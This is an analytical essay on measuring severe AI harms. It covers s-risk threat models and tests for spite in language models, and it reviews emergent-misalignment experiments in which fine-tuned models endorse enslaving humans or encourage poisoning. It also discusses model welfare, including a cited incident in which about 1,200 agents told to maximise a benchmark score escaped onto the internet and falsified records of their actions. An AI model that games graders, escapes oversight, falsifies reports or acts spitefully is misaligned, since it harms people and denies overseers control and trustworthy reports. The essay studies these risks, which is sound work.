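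Another reason to avoid extinction doesn't require settling which theory of population ethics is right. Survivors can change their minds, improve a bad world or, at worst, decide not to have children, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. This reason weakens as a future becomes harder to change. If an AI system or a regime has made mass suffering permanent, the victims can't correct the mistake either.

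A severity scale can allow for this uncertainty by placing both extinction and permanent mass suffering at its highest level, without ranking one above the other. Its designers would need a value for k only when an intervention made one outcome less likely but the other more likely. A scale that includes extinction but not permanent suffering implicitly treats extinction as worse, a ranking that a classical utilitarian would reject once 5% of people were at −100.

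## Threat models for suffering on an astronomical scale

Company frameworks cover ways that AI could cause mass death or economic damage. A small group of researchers starts instead from s-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering, and works backwards to the AI systems and human decisions that could cause such suffering. Their research is the most developed attempt to build AI threat models around suffering, and has led some of them to study whether language models can acquire traits such as spite.

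### From a grid of risks to a research programme

The idea grew out of a grid that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used to classify risks. One axis is scope, or how many individuals a risk affects, and the other is severity, or how bad the outcome is for each of them. In his 2017 talk *S-risks*, Daniel uses a fatal car crash as an example of high severity and small scope, and he places lifelong torture further along the severity axis. A DALY cannot represent an outcome worse than death, because its weights go no higher than the weight for death.

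Daniel then defines an s-risk as a risk at the far end of both axes, with severe suffering on a cosmic scale that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. A year earlier, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor had defined s-risks as risks of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", a phrase the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still quotes. Daniel explains that "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. An event can therefore meet one definition but not the other. If the future will contain a thousand times Earth's past suffering regardless, an event that adds ten times Earth's past suffering meets Daniel's definition but adds only 1% to the expected total.

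All four test outcomes are far too small to meet either definition of s-risk. S-risk research therefore does not address the suffering that counts of deaths and dollars miss in disasters of ordinary size, although some of the causes it studies could also produce such disasters.

Tobias Baumann, who wrote the book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), sorts s-risks by cause. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* summarises his three types: agential, where someone inflicts suffering on purpose; incidental, where suffering is a by-product of pursuing another goal; and natural, where no agent is involved.

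The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the successor to the institute where Daniel worked, does most of the research on AI systems. It is small, and its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* asks for $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget target. CLR has also found it difficult to work backwards from the outcome. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* states that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely, so CLR looks for traits in AI systems that would make many different paths worse.

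### How AI could cause vast suffering

Suffering can be a side effect of an economic aim. Farmers who keep hens in cages do not want them to suffer, but cages save money. The Center for Reducing Suffering imagines the same industry feeding a population spread across space. Daniel adds a case in which a powerful AI system pursues a harmless goal, such as making paperclips, and runs simulations or worker programs that can suffer. This case requires that digital minds can suffer.

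Conflict is a different mechanism, because it can make suffering useful to someone who is indifferent to it. An AI system that doesn't care about people can blackmail one that does by threatening to harm them. The online essay *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* suggests that aligning only one AI system could backfire, since it would give the others a reason to torture humans.

Threats are meant to work without anyone carrying them out, but they can fail. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems dividing a resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. If both do so before either can check what the other has done, the demands add up to 120% and neither successor can back down. Greater intelligence does not obviously prevent this, because the mistake comes from committing too early.

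As a remedy, DiGiovanni proposes a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. One example is a surrogate goal. A developer designs an AI system to care slightly more about something harmless, such as the survival of a worthless file, than about what it originally valued. A blackmailer then does best by threatening the file, and nobody suffers if the blackmailer carries out the threat. But the other side may refuse to take part if it suspects the arrangement will lead to more aggressive demands.

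Cruel or vengeful rulers could cause suffering on this scale deliberately. According to CLR's summary of earlier research by Althaus and Baumann, dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. *What is malevolence?* defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue, or fail to value, other people's well-being. It argues that people with worrying levels of malevolence are common enough, and likely enough to gain power, to affect the long-term future. AI could make such a ruler more dangerous because automated guards do not get tired or feel pity.

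An AI system might also end up with goals that narrowly miss what its developers intended. A system with goals far from human ones may have no use for people and kill them. One that has learned to keep people alive and safe, but not to care about their freedom or happiness, could lock them up indefinitely. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* argues that preventing extinction is a much simpler target than ensuring that humans flourish. If so, progress in alignment could turn some failures that would have killed people into ones that leave them alive and suffering. But most small errors would presumably produce a world only slightly worse than intended, so this threat model needs an account of which errors are dangerous.

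Totalitarian control matters mainly because it could make any of these outcomes last. If a regime had AI systems that watched everyone and never turned against it, people could have no way to end their suffering, even if the regime's founders were not especially cruel.

### What a test for spite would measure

Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, which CLR published in 2024 and has since replaced, lists properties that would make an AI system more likely to start or escalate a conflict. These include spite, which is a preference for frustrating what others want, and vengefulness, which is spite towards those the system believes have wronged it. Another is punitiveness, a tendency to impose disproportionate punishments.

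A simple formula shows what a test of spite has to detect. Suppose a model values an outcome at

u = own payoff − s × other's payoff

where s is zero for a purely selfish model, negative for a kind one and positive for a spiteful one. The model can choose between 10 points for each player, or 9 for itself and 2 for the other. The first option is worth 10 − 10s and the second 9 − 2s, so the model gives up a point to hurt the other player only if s is above one-eighth. Varying the payoffs narrows down s.

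The same choice can have other explanations. An envious model might pay to bring down a player who is ahead but not one who is behind, so a test should include both cases. Repeating the choice after the other player has cheated would test for vengefulness. Punitiveness is the hardest to isolate, because Taylor wants to distinguish it from desirable behaviour such as deterrence. One way would be to make the punishment secret, so that it cannot deter anyone, and see whether the model still pays for it.

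Researchers cannot yet check whether any of these tests predicts what a powerful AI system would do in a real conflict. Until they can, Taylor suggests checking whether different tests of one trait agree, whether the results hold up under small changes in wording, and which test best predicts behaviour in new situations.

Tests for weapons and cyberattacks measure what a model can do, so they do not cover these traits. Two models could be equally good at breaking into computers even if only one would accept a loss to hurt a rival. Taylor leaves tests of dangerous capabilities to other groups, reasoning that a model too weak to act on its own could hardly start a conflict its creators did not want. This division of labour is reasonable if someone else tests the traits. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) measures whether models choose harmful actions, but only in cybersecurity,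 chemical security, biosecurity and self-proliferation, so a model could do well on it and still recommend savage punishments.

### What experiments have found

CLR has studied how training might produce spite, but it described this research as unpublished in December 2025, and its list of publications for 2026 does not include the results. The project asked whether models trained on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, become spiteful elsewhere. The formula explains the worry. If the two payoffs always add up to 10, the other player gets 10 − own payoff, and

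u = own payoff − s × (10 − own payoff) = (1 + s) × own payoff − 10s

For any s of zero or more, the best choice is the one that gives the player the highest payoff. A selfish model and a spiteful one therefore play identically and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the selfish one.

CLR's published experiments deal with malicious behaviour more broadly. Its researchers helped discover emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task begins to behave badly on unrelated ones. In each of these studies, researchers fine-tuned language models on a set of examples and then asked them about other subjects:

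| Training examples | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, written without warning the user | Several, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases, such as that AI should enslave humans |
| Over 1,000 cases of gaming the grader on harmless tasks, such as writing poetry | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 encouraged users to poison their husbands and described setting up a dictatorship |
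| Unpopular tastes in music, architecture and atmosphere | Several, including GPT-4.1 | 15.9% misaligned answers on average from GPT-4.1 |

The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the character of whoever wrote them. In the first study, training on the same kind of insecure code did not cause misalignment when the user in the examples asked for it for a computer security class. According to CLR, this is because models learn bundles of traits that tend to occur together in human writing, so training that strengthens one trait also strengthens others.

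This also suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, researchers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, so the model is less likely to learn the trait as part of its general character. They leave the instruction out when the model is in use. In one demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since reported that prompts similar to the instruction can still bring out the trait.

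Other groups have come closer to measuring spite and cruelty. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) found that some models gave up part of their own gain to reduce another's advantage, while others maximised their own gain. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, which taught it to betray the opponent. The model then made more selfish choices in other tests, including one in which a player decides how much money to share. Selfishness is only s = 0, so this is weaker evidence about spite than the envy results in *neuralFOMO*.

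In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) strengthened features in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that correspond to the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The model became far more exploitative and callous in new scenarios but could still work out what other people felt. The difference was 10.62 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large, but a model's answers probably vary much less than people's, which would inflate the figure. In *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) produced similar traits through narrow fine-tuning.

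These experiments show that malice can come from training data with nothing cruel in it, so it is reasonable to test for malice before a model has much power. They do not show that models in ordinary use are malicious, because in most of them researchers set out to create bad behaviour. The Center on Long-Term Risk seems to agree that such testing is worthwhile, since its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) announces a narrower focus on malevolent traits. The update also mentions first tests of whether models make rash commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts and is unsure how well the evidence will apply to future AI systems.

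Even a perfect method for removing spite would not address some threat models. Taylor points out that an operator who wanted their fully obedient AI system to be vengeful would have no reason to use the method.

### The dispute over probability

No one has measured the probability of an s-risk, and most published estimates compare it with the probability of extinction. Daniel argued in 2017 that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, because both depend on technologies that people worried about extinction already expect. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes the worst s-risks as much less likely than extinction. Both claims can be true if the worst cases account for a small part of the total probability of s-risks. One participant in an online debate put the probability of an s-risk at a tenth of the probability that several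 AI systems gain power at about the same time, and called this a wild guess.

The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that the total is too high to ignore because there are many independent ways for an s-risk to happen. Proof that digital minds are impossible, for example, would do nothing to prevent a vast expansion of animal farming. If there are n independent paths, each with probability p, the chance that at least one occurs is

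1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten paths each have a 0.1% probability and are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 1%. The chance can be much lower if the paths share a requirement. Suppose all ten require the same development, which has a 0.2% chance of happening, and each then has an independent 50% chance. Each path still has a 0.1% probability, but the chance that at least one occurs is just under 0.2%. Many of the proposed paths share requirements, such as very powerful AI or expansion into space. The argument also depends on the probability of each path, which a long list of paths does not supply.

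Critics answer that futures full of suffering are a tiny part of all possible futures. Wonderful futures are too, they say, but people are trying to bring those about, and hardly anyone is aiming for mass misery. Daniel accepts that very few people would create suffering for its own sake, but replies that wars and factory farming did not require anyone to want suffering. This is a good reply, though it works better for by-products and conflict than for near misses, where the developers are trying to prevent suffering.

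Some critics also think that ordinary alignment work already reduces s-risks, so nobody needs a separate programme. Daniel agrees that the two overlap, but not completely. For example, making an AI system reliably shut down after 1,000 years would do little to prevent extinction, because the system could kill everyone before then, but it would end any suffering the system was causing. CLR's guide argues that alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks. The conflict mechanism supports the claim that alignment is not sufficient, because two AI systems could each serve their owners faithfully and still carry out terrible threats against each other.

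### An outcome missing from Bostrom's calculation

A debate in 2026 showed how leaving out fates worse than death can affect a decision. Bostrom (2026) asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when developing AI far more capable than humans would be best for people alive today. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough. His models, which use QALYs, suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

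One commenter objected that Bostrom compares ordinary life, greatly extended life and death, but leaves out the possibility that large numbers of people end up in inescapable servitude. The commenter thought this would be a typical result if powerful people aligned AI to themselves. Another replied that machines better than humans at everything would remove the economic reason for servitude, and that a merely selfish ruler might let everyone live in luxury. The first commenter answered that the powerful also enjoy dominating others.

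Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose a person can expect 40 more healthy years without superintelligence and 1,000 with it, if all goes well. Counting only death as a bad outcome, the gamble is worth taking at any risk below 96%. Now set the risk of death at 50% and add a probability q of 1,000 years in servitude, with each of those years b times as bad as a healthy year is good. The gamble is worth taking if

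1,000 × (0.5 − q) − 1,000 × b × q > 40

The value of q must be below 23% if b = 1, and below about 4% if b = 10. A fairly small chance of a fate worse than death can therefore reverse a decision that a 50% chance of death does not reverse.

Bostrom's omission reflects his narrow scope. He sets aside "arcane considerations" and warns in the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the best timeline all things considered depends on other important factors. Another commenter counted s-risks among the arcane considerations. That seems right for suffering on a cosmic scale, but less so for servitude, which has many precedents. The commenter noted that governments and AI companies already worry that their rivals will win permanently.

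### When a small probability dominates

The case for working on s-risks often rests on expected value, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, who have 40 years left on average. The expected loss is 5% of 320 billion life-years, or 16 billion. Suppose it also has a one in 100,000 chance of leaving ten trillion beings in severe suffering for 1,000 years. That would be 10^16 years of suffering, or 100 billion expected years. If a year of severe suffering is as bad as a lost year of life, the s-risk has about six times the expected harm of extinction, although it is 5,000 times less likely. Its expected harm would be greater than extinction's at any probability above 1.6 in a million.

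The comparison changes if extinction also counts as a loss of happy future lives. Suppose the same ten trillion beings could otherwise have lived happily for the same 1,000 years, so that both disasters prevent this:

| What counts | Expected loss from extinction | Expected loss from the s-risk | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of living people, and suffering | 16 billion | 100 billion | S-risk |
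| Missing happy lives as well | 500 trillion | 200 billion | Extinction |
| Both, with suffering weighted 10,000 times | 500 trillion | 1,000 trillion | S-risk |

In the second case, a year of suffering has to count about 5,000 times as much as a year of happiness before the s-risk matters more. An s-risk's size alone therefore does not make it the priority. The result also depends on how much it matters that happy lives never exist, which population ethicists have not settled.

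The main objection to relying on such sums is that someone can always imagine a larger harm. The Center for Reducing Suffering discusses Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for $100 and promises an infinite reward tomorrow. If any chance above zero counts, the victim should pay. Likewise, an s-risk researcher who raised the estimated number of sufferers from ten trillion to ten quadrillion would make the problem a thousand times as important in the calculation without learning anything about the world.

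Daniel replies that Pascal had no evidence for one hell over another, whereas estimates of s-risks are based on scientific theories and knowledge of history and technology. That evidence separates s-risks from the mugger's promise, but it does not help us choose between a probability of one in 100,000 and one in 100 million. In the first row of the table, which risk is larger depends on that choice.

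Ignoring probabilities below some cutoff would stop the mugger, but the cutoff would be arbitrary and the result would depend on how people divide up the risks. With a cutoff of one in a million, ten separate paths at half that probability would each be ignored, but would count in full if combined into a single entry. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), by Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, offers another approach, in which people set aside the effects on anyone for whom they have no idea which option is better and decide based on the rest. Kollin and colleagues think this favours helping people in the near future over trying to shape the distant one. CLR lists the paper among its own research, so even some of the people closest to this field doubt that people should choose what to work on just because the numbers at stake are vast.

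Language models are worth testing for spite regardless of these sums. A spiteful AI system would be dangerous to the people dealing with it long before it could affect trillions of beings, and the tests cost little compared with training.

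## Animals and AI systems as possible victims

Even a metric that weighs suffering carefully can miss most of it by excluding some of those who suffer. Outcome D, in which a billion farmed animals suffer, scores zero or close to it on nearly every measure that developers, lawmakers and health economists use. These measures may also omit suffering by AI systems, although nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer.

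### Grading what models write about animals

AnimalHarmBench, a test presented in 2025, measured how much a model's answers raised the risk of harm to animals. Its scoring tended to favour existing law. An answer lost points if it could help someone rescue animals illegally, while advice on legal intensive farming counted as neutral. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* acknowledges this flaw and introduces a replacement, which the developers renamed ANIMA in May 2026.

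The replacement has 26 questions. Some are directly about animals, such as whether fish feel pain. Others only touch on them, such as a request for help with a business proposal for cricket protein bars. Another language model grades each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply. These include whether the answer prioritizes severe harm over minor harm and many animals over few, and whether it admits uncertainty. Each question gets a score from 0 to 1, and a model's overall score is the average.

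Among the leading models tested, GPT-4.1 scored highest at 0.72, followed by Grok-4-fast at 0.704, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest at 0.65. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from 0.555 to 0.723 after researchers added 3,000 synthetic examples to its training data.

A high score may reflect style as much as concern for animals. Short answers and refusals lose points, and models that know the criteria in advance can score close to 100%. When asked whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar, Haiku chose the boar, partly because farmers can breed more pigs, and failed the criterion on prejudice. Gemini gave reasons for each choice but didn't choose, and passed. A commenter objected that species often correlates with traits that matter morally, so it can be reasonable to treat an octopus and a shrimp differently. That seems right, and any metric that assigns different capacities for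 suffering to different species also has to treat them differently.

The scores at least seem to come out in the right order. *An Empirical Review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* describes a test in which the benchmark correctly ranked the riskiness of five versions of one model, ranging from a simulated Cartesian dualist, meant to represent maximum harm, to a committed opponent of discrimination by species.

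*Speciesism in AI* (2025) uses 1,003 statements that express prejudice against animals, more than half of them about animals raised for meat. It tests whether models classify each statement as speciesist and, separately, as morally wrong. This can identify models that classify a statement as speciesist but not as wrong.

### From answers to actions

A model that writes kindly about animals may still harm them while carrying out a task. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents, using a benchmark called TAC. In one scenario, a user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville and doesn't mention animals. The model has seven options, including a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and a flamenco show. A program then checks which tickets the model bought and counts either a harmless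 booking or a refusal to book as a success.

Choosing at random would succeed 65% of the time across the 13 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did worse, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lowest at 19%. When the instructions described an ethical travel company that cares about animals, success rates rose by 48 percentage points on average, and Opus 4.8 reached 94%.

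The comparison with chance is limited evidence that models disregard animals, because Brazilek and colleagues wrote the harmful option to be the best match for each request. A model that gives users what they ask for will score below 65%, and so might a human travel agent. *Would Your AI Travel Agent Book a Bullfight* reports that a human comparison is under way and calls any inference to other domains speculative. The improvement under the ethical company's instructions is stronger evidence that models can take animals into account but often don't unless prompted, though some of it may reflect a general willingness to follow instructions.

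Models avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to do better on activities whose welfare problems attract more publicity, with a correlation of 0.58 across the scenarios. If the same pattern holds for farming, models may do worst with practices so ordinary that few people discuss them.

ANIMA grades text and TAC grades simulated purchases, so neither measures what happens to animals. The EU Code does not require developers to run such tests. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the Code, a developer always analyses the four mandatory risks, but analyses the risk to non-human welfare only if that risk meets further criteria.

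A test for outcome D would have to involve a farm. Farmers already monitor flocks with cameras, microphones and sensors, which can detect disease early but also let one worker look after more birds. Suppose an automated system manages a billion chickens with a painful leg condition, and easing the pain costs eight cents per bird but yields five cents' worth of extra meat. A system designed only to minimise net costs would leave the birds in pain, saving its owners $30 million. Evaluators could simulate such a farm, record a model's decisions and estimate how long the birds would spend in each grade of pain, using the Welfare Footprint Project's categories.

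### What Anthropic does about model welfare

In August 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end conversations in rare cases of persistent abuse. *Anthropic says some Claude models can now end 'harmful or abusive' conversations* quotes the company as "highly uncertain" about Claude's moral status and describes the feature as a precaution with little downside. The company did not claim that Claude was sentient.

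In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the ban covers only extreme cases with "no discernible purpose", not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or model testing. Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) reports that the main sanction is for Claude to end the conversation, and that the policy does not explicitly mention banning users. The announcement still drew a backlash, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes as part of a debate over whether software should be treated like a person.

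Anthropic also assesses model welfare in its system cards, which are its published reports on new models. The assessment of Claude Mythos Preview is 39 pages long, according to *Section 5*, an outside summary. The assessment covers whether the model has experiences or interests that matter for their own sake. Its evidence includes conversations with the model and findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside group. According to *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, Mythos Preview told Anthropic's staff in those conversations that the company's welfare assessments could not be trusted. This claim is no more reliable than the model's other statements about itself.

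Safety measures can themselves raise welfare concerns. Anthropic recorded some about an earlier version of Claude Fable 5's safeguards concerning language model development.

But Anthropic does not count a model's suffering as a catastrophic harm. It lists the welfare assessment of Mythos Preview separately from the tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment under that policy, with no category for harm to the models.

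A model's welfare could still affect the risk assessment indirectly. According to *Model Welfare*, another outside summary, Anthropic studies welfare partly because distress might cause a model to act in misaligned ways. Distress would then matter as a possible cause of harm to people, so two models that behaved identically would get the same risk rating even if only one was miserable.

### Whether concern for models makes them harder to control

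In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, mainly criticizes Claude's constitution, a document that Anthropic uses in training and that describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. He argues that AI systems have no feelings and that Anthropic's approach is dangerous, because a system trained to think it might have feelings could come to expect freedoms and rights. He writes that controlling such a system "may well be impossible".

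Suleyman cites an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, told to maximise their score on a benchmark, broke out onto the internet, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and falsified records of their actions. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had unfairly imprisoned them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft will not adopt comparable welfare measures.

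Someone can share this worry while taking AI welfare seriously. *Sympathy for the Model, or Welfare Concerns as Takeover Risk* accepts that Anthropic may study the question but objects to raising it in the constitution. It argues that a model may learn to act selfishly if it reads that it might have interests of its own.

Defenders of welfare research have several replies. Dataconomy reports that Larissa Schiavo of Eleos, responding to an earlier post by Suleyman, argued that companies can both protect people from harmful chatbots and consider the welfare of models. *Claude, Consciousness, and Exit Rights* defends letting Claude leave conversations as a step that has little downside and doesn't require believing Claude is conscious or trusting what it writes about itself. Training a model not to claim consciousness could also hide a problem. *Mustafa Suleyman's Seemingly Conscious AI Post*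 would treat a serious, sustained argument by an AI system for its own consciousness as an AI safety emergency, so it shouldn't be hidden.

The incident with the 1,200 agents only weakly supports Suleyman's argument. The agents escaped while pursuing a high score, so removing every mention of welfare from their training might not have stopped them. Researchers could test his prediction by training two copies of a model, one with the passages about moral status and one without, and comparing how often each resists shutdown or correction. If the passages made a large difference, that would be a good reason to remove them from training, but not to leave AI systems out of a harm metric, because a company can estimate a model's welfare without telling the model that it has any.

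Suleyman's point about circular reasoning matters more for measurement. If Anthropic trains Claude on a document that calls Claude's consciousness uncertain, Claude's expressions of uncertainty are not evidence about whether it is conscious. Hens are not trained on descriptions of their own consciousness, so their limping and efforts to avoid pain are much better evidence of suffering than Claude's words.

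### Discounting for uncertain sentience

Sentience, as most researchers use the word here, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A metric can include a being whose sentience is uncertain by discounting its suffering:

expected suffering = N × t × p × r × w

N is the number of beings, t is the time in years, p is the probability that they can suffer, and r is their capacity for suffering compared with a human's. The last term, w, measures how bad their condition is relative to that capacity, much as a disability weight does for people.

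In 2023, Rethink Priorities published estimates of animals' welfare ranges. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and worst experiences it can have, with the human range set at 1. The estimates can replace p × r as a whole, because they already allow for the chance that the animal isn't sentient. Researchers reviewed evidence on dozens of traits, such as whether an animal learns to avoid pain, and combined it using several models that weigh the traits differently. The estimates assume that welfare consists of pleasure and pain.

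The score for D depends first on which animals suffer. The table uses w = 0.396, on the assumption that their condition is as bad for them, relative to their range, as moderate depression is for a person.

| Animals in D | Median welfare range | 5th to 95th percentile | D in DALY equivalents, median | D, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 | 204 million | 2 million–408 million |
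| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 | 131 million | 0.8 million–344 million |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0–0.513 | 22 million | 0–203 million |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0–1.149 | 12 million | 0–455 million |

At the median for chickens, D is 33 times as bad as C, the depression of ten million people, and about as bad as 2.9 million human deaths. At the 5th percentile, D is less bad than C but still worse than B, the ten-year confinement.

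The condition of the animals matters just as much. If the automated system makes the chickens' lives only slightly worse, so that w = 0.01, the median score falls to 3.3 million and the low score falls to 20,000, which is less than half the score for the 1,000 deaths in A. D's score varies by a factor of about 17,000 between the lowest and highest figures for chickens.

Giving extra weight to intense suffering can reduce the animals' share of the total harm. Suppose chickens are certainly sentient, but their narrower range makes their pains less intense than the human equivalents. If harm rises with the square of intensity, D is 11 times as bad as C instead of 33 times. If it rises with the fourth power, the two are almost equal. Under lexical priority, D might not count at all, because a chicken's worst pain might never reach the threshold. People who want harm metrics to focus on agony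 may therefore disagree with people who want them to include chickens, unless animals can suffer as intensely as humans do.

### Guesses and vast numbers

The obvious objection is that these inputs are guesses. The upper estimate for shrimp implies that a shrimp may have a wider range of feeling than a person, which is hard to believe. Nobody can check a welfare range against the truth, whereas researchers can at least ask a depressed person how they feel. The traits are also indirect evidence, and experts disagree about how much each one shows.

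This is a good reason not to quote 131 million as a measurement, but the estimates are still useful because some comparisons hold over most of the range. Anyone who accepts the 5th percentile estimate for chickens and the assumption about their condition should think D is more than 17 times as bad as A. The same conclusion doesn't follow for salmon and shrimp, because their low estimates are zero.

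Expected values also obscure differences in risk. A 10% chance that an animal has the full human capacity for suffering produces the same discount as certainty that it has a tenth of that capacity. But if the doubt is about sentience, it applies to every animal of that species. Either all of a billion shrimp can suffer or none can, so adding more shrimp doesn't average out the risk.

If farmed chickens generally suffered as badly as in the example, about 21 billion of them would add as many DALY equivalents each year as all human illness and early death, and farmers keep more chickens than that at any one time. If a threshold simply added together the harm to animals and people, ordinary farming decisions could therefore count as catastrophes and distract developers from pandemics. Some animal advocates think this only shows how bad farming is, but most lawmakers would probably conclude that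 the metric was flawed.

Company definitions already join different kinds of harm with "or", so they could include a separate threshold for animals. A developer could then review any use of its model likely to cause severe suffering to, say, 100 million animals, without deciding how many chickens equal one person. As with chatbots, the developer should count only the suffering that the AI system adds.

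AI systems are even harder to put into the formula. It is unclear whether N should count models, running copies or conversations. Suppose ten million copies run for a year with a human capacity for suffering, in a state as bad as moderate depression. If the probability of sentience is 1%, the score is about 40,000 DALY equivalents, close to A. If the probability is one in a million, the score is four. Suleyman and the researchers at Eleos would choose very different values of p, and no experiment so far can settle which value is right. The value of w is also a guess, since a sentient model might be content.

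### Precautions without a score

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposes a way to act without these multiplications. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough to help people identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. He argues that people should take precautions in proportion to those risks, without first having to decide whether the probability of sentience is 30% or 80%.

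Birch would ask panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to judge what is proportionate. The panels would ask whether a measure is ethically permissible in principle, adequate to reduce the risk, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar cases. For the farm in the earlier example, a panel could consider a rule that automated systems must ease painful leg conditions when this costs less than ten cents per bird. The panel would hardly need to discuss the birds' welfare range, because chickens easily qualify as sentience candidates and the remedy is cheap.

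Language models are a harder case for Birch. Their training data is full of human descriptions of feelings, so they can produce convincing signs of sentience whether or not they feel anything. He calls this the gaming problem and wants researchers to look for evidence in how the systems work internally. Letting Claude end an abusive conversation has little downside, so it is easy to defend even without such evidence. Giving up a safety test because it might distress a model would need a much stronger justification.

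Birch's approach is better suited to decisions about particular precautions than to comparisons between disasters. It cannot show whether D is worse than C, and the word "proportionate" allows a panel to value animals very little. A developer that can fund only one new evaluation, either on mass depression or on automated farms, would still have to compare the two. The formula could help by showing which assumptions determine the answer, even if nobody trusted the total.
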